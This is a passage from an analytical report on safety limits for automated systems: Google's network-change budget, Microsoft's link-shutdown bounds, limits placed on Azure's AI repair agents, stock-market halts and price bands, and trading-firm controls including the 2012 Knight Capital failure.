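In another outage, the capacity budget failed because it was calculated incorrectly. A mismatch between two sets of settings made switches divide traffic equally among links of different speeds, which reduced the usable capacity. If one link can carry 100 units and another 40, a proportional split can use all 140, but an equal split fills the slower link when total traffic reaches 80. CAPA's monitoring at the time did not account for this reduction, so the faulty change continued to spread until packets were lost. Google has since corrected the calculation.

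Health signals can also disappear along with the equipment they describe. After someone assigned new racks to the wrong data centre, one workflow deleted the records of existing switches as a first step towards re-adding them with new locations. A second workflow detected the missing records and removed the live switches from service. The programs that sent test packets ran on servers behind those switches and shut down too, so the monitoring registered no packet loss. Slower changes would not have helped, because the system had no signal that would have made it stop. Checking that the switches were drained of traffic would have helped, but CAPA did not yet do this.

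One remedy is to check a controller's inputs with a separate program. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran such a program for four weeks alongside a working long-distance network, without letting it intervene. The program raised no false alarms and caught the only input known to be wrong. A single detection is little evidence, but in simulation the program also caught every case in which traffic estimates were off by 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms even with up to 30% of router signals missing or corrupted.

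CAPA can also block work that should proceed. A workflow might request drains of two of the four bundles and wait for both before starting. Because the budget never allows the second, the workflow holds the first indefinitely, and other workflows queue behind it until a person intervenes. A large outage can disable the regulation layer, which relies on services that need the network. Google keeps separate emergency tools for that case and regularly tests them on a small scale.

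No software limit stops a technician from unplugging the wrong cable, which caused one of the outages.

### How much of the improvement is due to CAPA

There was no control group, because Google's customers would not accept an experiment that left some of them without protection. A trial would also have to run for years, because rare, severe outages matter so much. Google kept adding and adjusting features, so there is no single dividing date for a before-and-after comparison.

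Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the series does not establish causation, but they credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was Google's only investment in protecting the network against faulty operations. However, other work could have shortened the same outages. *Improving Network Availability with Protective ReRoute* describes a Google technique that lets a connection switch to another path when its packets stop arriving, whatever caused the failure. If the test packets benefited from it, some outages may have fallen below the 5% threshold without CAPA.

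The published series leaves out outages that were not triggered by operations, such as those caused by broken cables or surges in traffic. CAPA is not designed to prevent these, so they would have made a useful comparison. If they had also fallen by about 70%, better equipment or rerouting would be a more likely explanation than CAPA for the drop in operation-triggered outages.

A large effect is still plausible. Incidents fell steeply, the mechanisms stopped real faults in the recorded near misses, and engineers have reproduced past failures to test the safeguards. But the 73% is the change in Google's incident rate, not the effect of CAPA, and it cannot be divided among the individual limits.

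The evaluation also counts only the outages that CAPA failed to prevent, not the safe operations it delayed. Google treated the tradeoff between safety and speed as out of scope, so another operator cannot learn from the results whether a slightly looser limit would have been just as safe.

### Why Google does not slow route updates

CAPA restricts planned changes, but when a link breaks, the controllers in the production layer can still reroute traffic at full speed. Google considered limiting these routing updates too, because several past outages had spread through them, but decided against it.

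New capacity can usually wait 15 minutes, but traffic sent to a broken link is lost until the route changes. If rerouting normally takes one second, a 15-minute wait would make the loss last 900 times as long. Google accepts the risk of fast rerouting as long as the resulting failures are rare and stay within one cluster, so it relies on separation instead of a rate limit for these changes.

The fast controllers have one limit of their own. If many switches stop responding, the controllers treat this as lost contact with working equipment and leave the existing routes in place. Otherwise they might crowd all the traffic onto the few switches that still respond. In one outage this assumption was wrong, because a configuration change had made the switches unhealthy. The controllers did not program new routes, which made recovery harder. Kubernetes runs the same risk when it infers the state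 of unreachable machines.

### Microsoft's bound on shutting down links

An earlier study measured a capacity limit on a controller that does react to faults. Dirty connectors and damaged optical cables corrupt packets, and reducing traffic does not help because the error rate hardly depends on load. Cloud companies therefore use software that automatically shuts down bad links, as long as each switch keeps a minimum share of its links towards the core.

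For *Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks* (2017), Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues monitored 350,000 links in 15 data centres for seven months. They estimate that without the automatic shutdowns, corruption would have destroyed about 100 times as many packets. Even with the shutdowns, corruption destroyed about as many packets as congestion did.

A limit on each switch is a poor way to protect the capacity of the whole network. Suppose a switch has five links to the next level, and each switch there has five links to the core, making 25 paths. If the limit lets every switch drop to 60% of its links, each may be left with three, and then only 3 × 3 = 9 paths (36%) survive. Requiring each switch to keep about 77% of its links guarantees 60% of the paths, because 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6. But in the study's example, that stricter limit lets the software disable only 4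 of 16 bad links, although it could safely disable 12.

Zhuo and colleagues designed CorrOpt, which counts complete paths before it disables a link. They simulated it using three months of fault records from two data centres. When at least 75% of paths had to remain, CorrOpt reduced corruption losses by a factor of a thousand to a million compared with the per-switch bound. When the minimum was 25%, the two performed alike, because both allowed nearly every bad link to be disabled.

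These gains come from simulation. The company deployed only CorrOpt's repair advice, in more than 70 data centres. When technicians followed the advice, 80% of repairs succeeded at the first attempt, up from 50% before. The overall rate was only 58%, partly because technicians ignored the advice in about 30% of the cases the researchers reviewed.

Any capacity bound also keeps some faulty equipment in use. With capacity minimums of 50% to 75%, up to 15% of bad links had to stay on. Joshi et al. (2023) attribute that figure to Microsoft's data centres and propose resending corrupted packets across the same link, which reduces the harm without removing capacity. Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues (2025) criticise simple safety checks more generally in *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking*, and report that estimating the effect on users' connections can lead to far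 better choices of which equipment to take out of use.

### Newer results from working systems

More recent reports cover controllers with wider authority but give weaker evidence. Subraveti's *Backbone Change Management* (2025) reports over a million automated network operations a year "without major incidents", with people involved in fewer than 0.5% of them. The presentation describes health checks before and after each operation but gives no earlier incident rate for comparison.

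*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), by a member of Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes AI agents that repair a large cloud network. Limits cap how often the agents act and how many devices they affect at once, and the system blocks any action whose predicted impact is too large. If repairs of one type fail too often, the agents automatically lose some of their authority over that type. The agents resolved over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories. Fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and none of those visibly affected customers.

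Malik's *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) adds that agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human help and caused no incidents in the two most serious classes. Average repair time fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. But the incidents that qualify are those the agents are best able to handle, so the two averages may cover incidents of different difficulty. Neither paper gives the number of autonomous repairs or the rate of serious incidents under human engineers, so the lack of serious incidents caused by agents cannot show whether the limits prevented any.

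Meta has measured unnecessary trips, which Google's study left out. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes health checks that pause or reverse a software update when a service gets worse, across Meta's services in general and not only its networks. Over one year, the company cut the rate of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found the company's figures only slightly too low.

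False alarms cause delays and also weaken protection, because engineers stop investigating checks that are usually wrong, or try to remove them. Accurate checks also become outdated as services change. Meta now lets engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which real faults it would have caught and how often it would have stopped a good update. The paper gives no matching figure for harmful updates that the checks missed, so some of the fall in false alarms could have come from changes that also let more harmful updates through. Most service owners never changed the default check, and improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

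## Market data on trading halts and price bands

Stock markets provide better data on limits than data centres do. Exchanges publish many of their rules and record halts to the second, so outside economists can check the exchanges' own conclusions. But an exchange has a harder job than Google, because the trading programs it restrains belong to competing firms. It can't rewrite their code or decide which of them should give way, and can only refuse or delay their orders. Many firms restrict their own programs too, but an exchange's limits apply to everyone in the market at once.

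### How the limits work

A *market-wide halt* stops trading in every share when the market falls too far. In the US, software checks once a second how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, is from its previous close. A *price band* prevents trades in a single share at prices too far from its recent average. South Korea also has a *sidecar*, which briefly blocks sell orders from trading programs but lets ordinary trading continue.

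The US halt levels below come from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), a group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed past halts. The Korean rules come from Han's *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall* (2026) and UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026).

| Limit | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | Index 7% or 13% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt, once a day for each level |
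| US market-wide halt, level 3 | Index 20% below the previous close | Market closes for the day |
| US price band, large company | Best prices stuck at a band, usually 5% from the recent average, for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that share |
| Korean sidecar | Index futures down more than 5% for a minute | Program sell orders stop for five minutes |
| Korean market-wide halt, level 1 | Index down at least 8% for a minute | 20-minute halt |

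The official name for the US price bands is "limit up, limit down". The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the arithmetic in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of the Impact of Straddle States on Options Market Quality* (2016). The *reference price* is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share at $40, the 5% bands are

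**$40 × 0.95 = $38 and $40 × 1.05 = $42**

Suppose a faulty program starts selling a share heavily, and the share's lower price band is $38. If the best offer to buy is $37.80 and the best offer to sell is $38.20, nobody can sell at $37.80, but a buyer can still pay $38.20. If the best offer to sell then drops to $38, the share enters a *limit state* and a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if buyers take the shares on offer at $38 or the sellers withdraw before the clock runs out. Otherwise trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait avoids many unnecessary pauses, because more than 90% of limit states end within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

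The reference price follows the share price, so a slow fall never reaches the band. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, and it could lose 45% of its value in an hour without a pause. The market-wide halt is measured from the previous day's close, so a slow fall would trigger it, but only if the fall is in the index.

A wrong reference price can also cause pauses. When a share opened in the morning without a trade, the original rule set a reference price that triggered pauses at inaccurate levels. There were significantly fewer pauses after the exchanges corrected the rule.

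### Five seconds in May 2010

The exchanges introduced price bands because of a crash on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell suddenly, was down about 9% at around 2:45 p.m., and recovered within minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell later at a price set now) on the S&P 500, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These contracts let investors bet on the whole market in a single trade.

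The market-wide halt did not trigger. At the time, a first-level halt required a 10% fall and could not occur after 2:30 p.m., so only a 20% fall would have stopped the market that late in the day. The exchanges have since lowered the first threshold to 7% and extended the hours in which it applies.

The futures exchange, CME, had a separate limit. Many investors place *stop orders*, which become orders to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, so one order can trigger another, as failures do in the branching model. CME's software pauses trading when such a chain could move the price too far. It paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m.

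The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, jointly found that selling pressure partly eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause (report quoted in Drum, 2010). Prices stabilised when trading resumed. The fund manager's program, the original seller, kept selling until 2:51, after the recovery had begun. Most people cannot reconsider a trade in five seconds, but trading programs can cancel and replace orders in that time.

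CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with leading to the rally. CME has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. If the fall had been equally likely to end in any five-second stretch of those 13 minutes, the chance of it ending during the pause would have been 1 in 156. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because the software paused trading during a steep fall, when low prices were already likely to attract buyers.

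The pause did not protect individual shares. The Working Group notes that about 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded for one cent. Exchanges first responded with a simple trading halt for each share, then began replacing it with price bands in April 2013.

### August 2015: one limit stayed silent and another acted 1,278 times

US shares fell sharply at the open on 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. The main official account is the SEC research note *Equity Market Volatility*, whose summary appears under the same title on Hedge Fund Alpha.

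The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% below its previous close, past the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt. No halt followed, because the threshold applies to the index itself, which showed a fall of only 5.2%. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m. it had opened only 38% of the index companies it lists. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it understated the fall.

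The calculation had in effect failed static. It used old data, so the measurement was wrong at the most critical time and the halt did not trigger. Nobody knows whether a halt would have helped.

The price bands, by contrast, caused 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported that more than 80% of them involved exchange-traded products. Most of these products are *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if they don't know what the holdings are worth, or if a pause might stop them after they have completed only half the trade.

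The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds and found that 90 had paused. (The detailed figures support this count, although the covering memo gives 90 as the number that did not pause.) Of the 90, only 16 paused once, 50 paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. At five minutes per pause, that last fund was out of the market for at least 55 minutes.

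The memo also compares three funds that track the S&P 500. The prices of two stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures. The third, from iShares, strayed far from it, and trading in that fund paused twice. Between those pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the usual size, against about six times for the other two funds. All three held much the same shares, so the shares' value can't explain the difference. The pauses may have driven traders away from the iShares fund, or an early shortage of buyers may have caused both the pauses and the wide gap.

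Restarting trade after a pause was a weak point. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that exchanges had no common rules for it and that this may have added to the volatility. Since November 2017, no exchange may resume trading in a paused share until the share's main exchange has held an auction. If the auction price would fall outside an allowed range, the main exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range. This gives buyers more time to arrive and makes an immediate second pause less likely.

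### Thresholds that were too close together

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988 and set the thresholds in index points. The first threshold was 250 points, or about 12% of the Dow. They later raised it to 350, but the Dow rose faster. By 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%, a drop that had occurred on 11 days since 1945.

Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. that day and resumed at 3:06. The index then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market early. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low, and the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds. Many in the industry also thought that the small gap between the two thresholds and the prospect of an early close encouraged people to sell after the first halt.

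*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the EU markets regulator ESMA, describes how China repeated that design in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market reached both thresholds. On 7 January it closed 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt, so investors could trade for only about 15 minutes. The Chinese regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

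After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to lock investors in for the day. Under current US and Korean rules, the market closes for the day after a 20% fall, so after a first halt at 7% or 8% it has to fall at least 12 points more. Investors who feared being locked in therefore had a much stronger reason to sell quickly in China. But prices were already falling when the rule took effect, and one week of trading is too little to tell how far they would have fallen without it.

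### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide halts acted four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The Working Group's report gives these figures, with falls measured from the previous close:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

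The mechanism worked as intended. Exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination with the futures market was weaker. CME staff waited for notice on a conference call and then halted their contracts by hand, about a minute after each trigger. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began.

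It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The index fell further after all four, and on three of the days it closed below the 7% threshold. The Working Group, whose members run the exchanges or trade on them, notes that prices became less volatile after trading resumed and concludes that the halts appear to have worked without causing harm. The report compares the four days with calmer days in January and with other volatile days that spring, but the index fell by 7% or more only on the days with halts. The comparison can't show how trading would have gone after an equally steep fall without a halt.

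*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* made a more formal comparison and found that the halts increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening. But they also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. A study by the exchanges' global trade body, summarised by DerivSource, was more favourable. It found that, on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Both findings may be right if the first minutes are disorderly and buyers return afterwards.

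The March halts also tested the new reopening auctions. At the time, some exchanges extended the auction and widened its price range after a market-wide halt, but Nasdaq did not. Funds without this protection were more likely to pause again, both within five minutes and within 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, which may partly explain the result. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

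### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea's exchange halted its main share market on 6 November 2026, for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counted the 7 July halt as the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever. The exchange had therefore imposed only six such halts before 2026.

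The July episode also triggered the sidecar, the limit aimed at trading programs. It blocked their sell orders for five minutes from 10:23 a.m., but prices kept falling and the full halt followed at 1:51 p.m. Programs could still sell after the five minutes had passed. The sidecar may have slowed the fall, but one day's data isn't enough to tell. On 15 October the index closed down 7.6%, close to the 8% level at which trading had stopped.

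Ten halts in a year don't prove that the limit failed. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish price swings caused by new information from those caused by panic or a temporary shortage of buyers. A halt can give buyers time to arrive, but it mostly just delays a fall caused by bad news. The Korean falls followed such news. For example, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a fall that followed fighting between the United States and Iran.

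### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Investors who fear that a halt will trap them could sell early and push the price to the threshold, causing the fall that the halt is supposed to interrupt. Guillaumie and colleagues trace this idea, the *magnet effect*, to Subrahmanyam (1994).

For example, an index might be down 6% while investors plan to sell 10 units of shares an hour for the rest of the afternoon. The market can absorb that much without a further fall, but each extra unit lowers the index by 0.05 percentage points. Without a halt rule, the index stays down 6%. If fear of a halt at 7% makes investors sell 30 units in the next hour, the 20 extra units lower the index by one percentage point and trigger the halt.

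*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models a market that halts trading at a set threshold. Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so those who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their risk as the market nears the threshold. In the model, the mere existence of the rule lowers prices, raises volatility and makes a halt more likely.

Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) used a laboratory market to test whether traders hurry to trade before a possible halt and whether their hurry distorts prices. Participants traded under a rule that could close the market, a rule that could halt it temporarily, or no such rule. The threat of closure made people trade earlier, but prices strayed from the asset's true value by about the same amount in all three cases.

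Evidence from real markets is divided, as the review by Guillaumie and colleagues shows:

- **Taiwan:** Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this for the lower one.
- **India:** Nath (2005) found that trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper one.
- **South Korea:** Du and colleagues (2005) also found a magnet effect.
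- **United States:** Brogaard and Roshak (2016) found none. They used the fact that the SEC introduced single-share halts in stages, so they could compare shares that had the rule with shares that did not yet have it. The rule made extreme price movements rarer and smaller, apparently because well-informed traders held back some of their orders to avoid causing a halt.

Brogaard and Roshak's comparison is the strongest of these because it includes shares without the rule. However, it covers short halts in single shares, and a trader facing a wait of a few minutes has less to fear than one who may have to wait until the next day.

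The Working Group also rejects a magnet effect at the US thresholds. It argues that prices in March 2020 fell past 7% and stopped short of 13%, so neither threshold seems to have attracted them. The fall past 7% is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would speed up the fall before the halt, and a further fall afterwards doesn't show whether that happened. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after overnight news, which left little time for a rush to sell. The index turned back after falling 6.1% on 11 March and 12.2% on 16 March, which is more useful evidence, but two near misses can't rule out a modest effect.

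The magnet effect seems most likely when a halt is long and the threshold is close, as in China, and least likely with brief halts in single shares. Subrahmanyam suggested making halts partly random so that traders can't time their selling. About half of the EU exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined keep their thresholds secret, which has a similar effect. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether secrecy helps. Uncertainty about when a halt will end may also discourage buyers.

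### What a halt in one share does to others

Halting trading in one share can shift selling to another, much as tripping a power line shifts its current to neighbouring lines. Suppose a fund needs to raise $100 million and plans to sell $50 million of each of two shares. If trading in one is halted, the fund may sell $100 million of the other.

Studies disagree about whether halting trading in one share protects others. According to the review by Guillaumie and colleagues, Brugler and Linton (2014) found that a halt after a price fall on the London Stock Exchange worsened later trading in that share but helped to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. Cui and Gozluklu (2016) found that halts in US shares could instead raise volume and volatility in shares that were still trading. They linked this to traders who bet on pairs of shares moving together and need both to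 be available. Liu and Zeng (2019) show in theory how halts can make otherwise unrelated shares fall together in stressed markets.

These findings are compatible. A halt may stop bad prices in one share from misleading traders in others while also sending impatient sellers elsewhere. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many investors need cash at once, so a study of mostly ordinary days will miss the worst cases.

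Guillaumie and colleagues studied shares that trade on several exchanges, using data on 8,896 halts on 20 European exchanges between April and December 2016. The exchanges did not coordinate their halts, so a share could be halted on its main exchange while remaining open for trading on a smaller one. When this happened, trading on the smaller exchange nearly stopped too, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. Sellers could otherwise have moved to the smaller exchange and overwhelmed it. The researchers call this effect a "hidden" circuit breaker.

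Investors who traded on the smaller exchanges faced higher costs. In the ten minutes after a halt, the gap between buying and selling prices for small companies' shares widened there by an average of 3.3 hundredths of a percent, compared with 0.3 hundredths on the exchange that had halted.

### Why cause is hard to establish

In the same European data, volatility was lower in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before it. The halts may not have caused the drop, because they happen only when volatility is unusually high. If a share's volatility is normally 10 and a halt requires 30, it will probably be closer to 10 a little later with or without a halt. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of what would have happened without the halts.

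The main comparison also had to leave out repeated halts, because it needed ten minutes of normal trading on either side. After repeated halts on 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, volatility fell far more than it had after ordinary halts, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed instead of widening. This could mean that halts help most in a crisis, or simply that conditions had further to recover.

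European exchanges restart trading after a halt with an auction, and some also hold a scheduled auction at midday. Guillaumie and colleagues compared the two by measuring how much of the price change that earlier trading could not predict had already appeared in the auction price. The share was about 34% after a halt and 12% at midday. Auctions after halts therefore seem to help the market find a new price, although there is also more new information to absorb at those times.

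The SEC's study of price bands examined *options*, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Firms that sell options protect themselves by trading the share, so a band that blocks those trades should make options more expensive to trade. The gap between buying and selling prices for options did widen when a share reached its band, but it widened about as much when the share came within 1% of triggering the limit. The large price movement alone may therefore have caused the widening. Alternatively, traders may have reacted because they expected the limit to take effect, in which case the limit also influenced these near misses.

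A limit's effect is easiest to measure when the limit changes but the market does not. Until 2020, US price bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading and narrowed at 9:45 a.m., so a share could hit its band without any change in price. The SEC's graphs suggest that the narrowing briefly made options harder to trade, but nobody tested whether this effect could be due to chance. The narrowing also caused a burst of unnecessary pauses every morning.

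The exchanges therefore proposed using the narrower bands from the start of the day. Past data suggested that this could quadruple limit states in shares at the opening, but the exchanges expected traders to adjust their prices to the new bands. The SEC approved the change and asked the exchanges to check that prediction afterwards. The new bands took effect on 24 February 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 3.4% at the start of the pandemic sell-off. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after would mix the effect of the bands with that of the pandemic.

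Overnight trading will present a similar difficulty, because US exchanges will have no earlier overnight sessions without price bands for comparison. The SEC has approved bands for the new overnight hours, and the LULD Plan, through which the exchanges run the bands, gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start date for both.

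## Reports on trading firms: order limits and kill switches that were missing or weak

Unlike an exchange, the firm that runs a trading program can block a faulty order before sending it and switch the program off. Regulators published detailed findings on how such limits performed at Knight Capital, a US broker, in 2012 and at Citigroup's London trading arm in 2022. Both firms had limits but still lost money, Knight nearly ten times as much as Citigroup.

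### Limits on a firm's own programs

Trading firms use all the main kinds of limit except priority changes:

- **Price collar:** a bound that blocks orders priced too far from the market.
- **Maximum order size:** a bound on the value of one order or the number of shares in it.
- **Credit and position caps:** budgets for how much a client, a trading desk or the whole firm may owe or hold.
- **Message-rate cap:** a budget for how many orders, changes and cancellations a program may send in a given time.
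- **Execution throttle:** a budget for how often a trading strategy may run before the system disables it and waits for a person to re-enable it.
- **Kill function:** a kill switch that cancels the firm's open orders. It also has to block new ones, or a faulty program will simply replace those it has lost.

Limits on single orders and limits on totals catch different mistakes. Suppose a program has to buy 10,000 shares at $40 each, in orders of 100 shares, and the firm's maximum order value is $50,000. If somebody types in 10 million shares and the program sends them as a single order, the maximum blocks it because the order is worth $400 million.

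But if the program fails to register that it has finished, it keeps sending orders worth $4,000 each, and every one passes. At 20 orders a second, it also stays within a message-rate cap of 50. A position cap of $1 million would stop it after 12.5 seconds. A check against the original 10,000 shares would stop it before it bought any more than that. Knight's fault was a repeating one like this, while Citigroup's began with a typing error.

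Who can override a limit also matters. A *hard block* stops the order whatever the trader wants, while a *soft block* is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a block that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block. ESMA also says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring a deliberate action from the trader, such as retyping the order's details.

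### What the law requires

In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders of the wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The firm must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule sets no figures for the thresholds and does not mention a kill switch.

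The EU standard is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders call RTS 6, requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, message limits and execution throttles. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event.

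Article 12 of RTS 6 covers the kill function, which ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains as the ability to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately at any or all trading venues. The article covers only cancellation. A separate article requires arrangements for shutting down the trading program without causing disorder in the market and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind.

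Recent changes have mostly concerned how to apply these duties. ESMA's February 2026 briefing adds detail on testing and adjusting limits but is not binding. Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists the kill switch among that version's key provisions. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes plans by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, to move a related standard, RTS 7, into its rulebook and revoke another, RTS 8. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

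### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

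The old code, called Power Peg, kept sending child orders until a counter showed that it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once the parent order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

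From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously.

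Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the share price moved by over 10%.

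#### Limits that could not see the fault

Knight ran most of its checks for faulty orders before the orders reached SMARS, when the 212 parent orders were still normal. The fault arose after those checks, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A cap on the size of each order leaving SMARS would hardly have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The error showed in the number of trades, which was nearly 19,000 for each parent order.

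SMARS had a price collar set at 9.5% from the best price available when the parent order arrived. The collar did not apply to opening-auction orders received before the market opened, including these 212. Even if it had applied, it would not have stopped orders in any share whose price moved less than 9.5%.

ESMA's 2026 briefing addresses this gap. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that a looping program cannot exceed the original amount. For more than a year, the SEC's rule had already required Knight to reject duplicate orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

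#### A limit with nothing attached to it

The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. At the average rate of trading, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. The final positions, counting purchases and sales together, were more than 3,000 times the limit.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, so they had to remember them, and it raised no automatic alerts. Its figures also lagged on busy days. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

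That mixture would have made $2 million a poor setting for an automatic stop, since ordinary business might have triggered it. But even a stop at $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds at the average rate, provided it used current data. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

#### The repair that spread the fault

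Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. If orders were spread evenly over the eight servers, the share that went wrong rose from one eighth to all.

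Rolling back to an earlier version is normally a cautious step, and designers of repair agents rely on it. In this case, the engineers restored the old software, but incoming orders still used the flag, which earlier orders had not. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses even if nobody knew their cause. But it would also have cut off a system that handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares, and that was a hard decision for engineers to make without instructions. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

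Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading arm a total of about £61.6 million over a much simpler error. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through each control. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, adds the history of those controls in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

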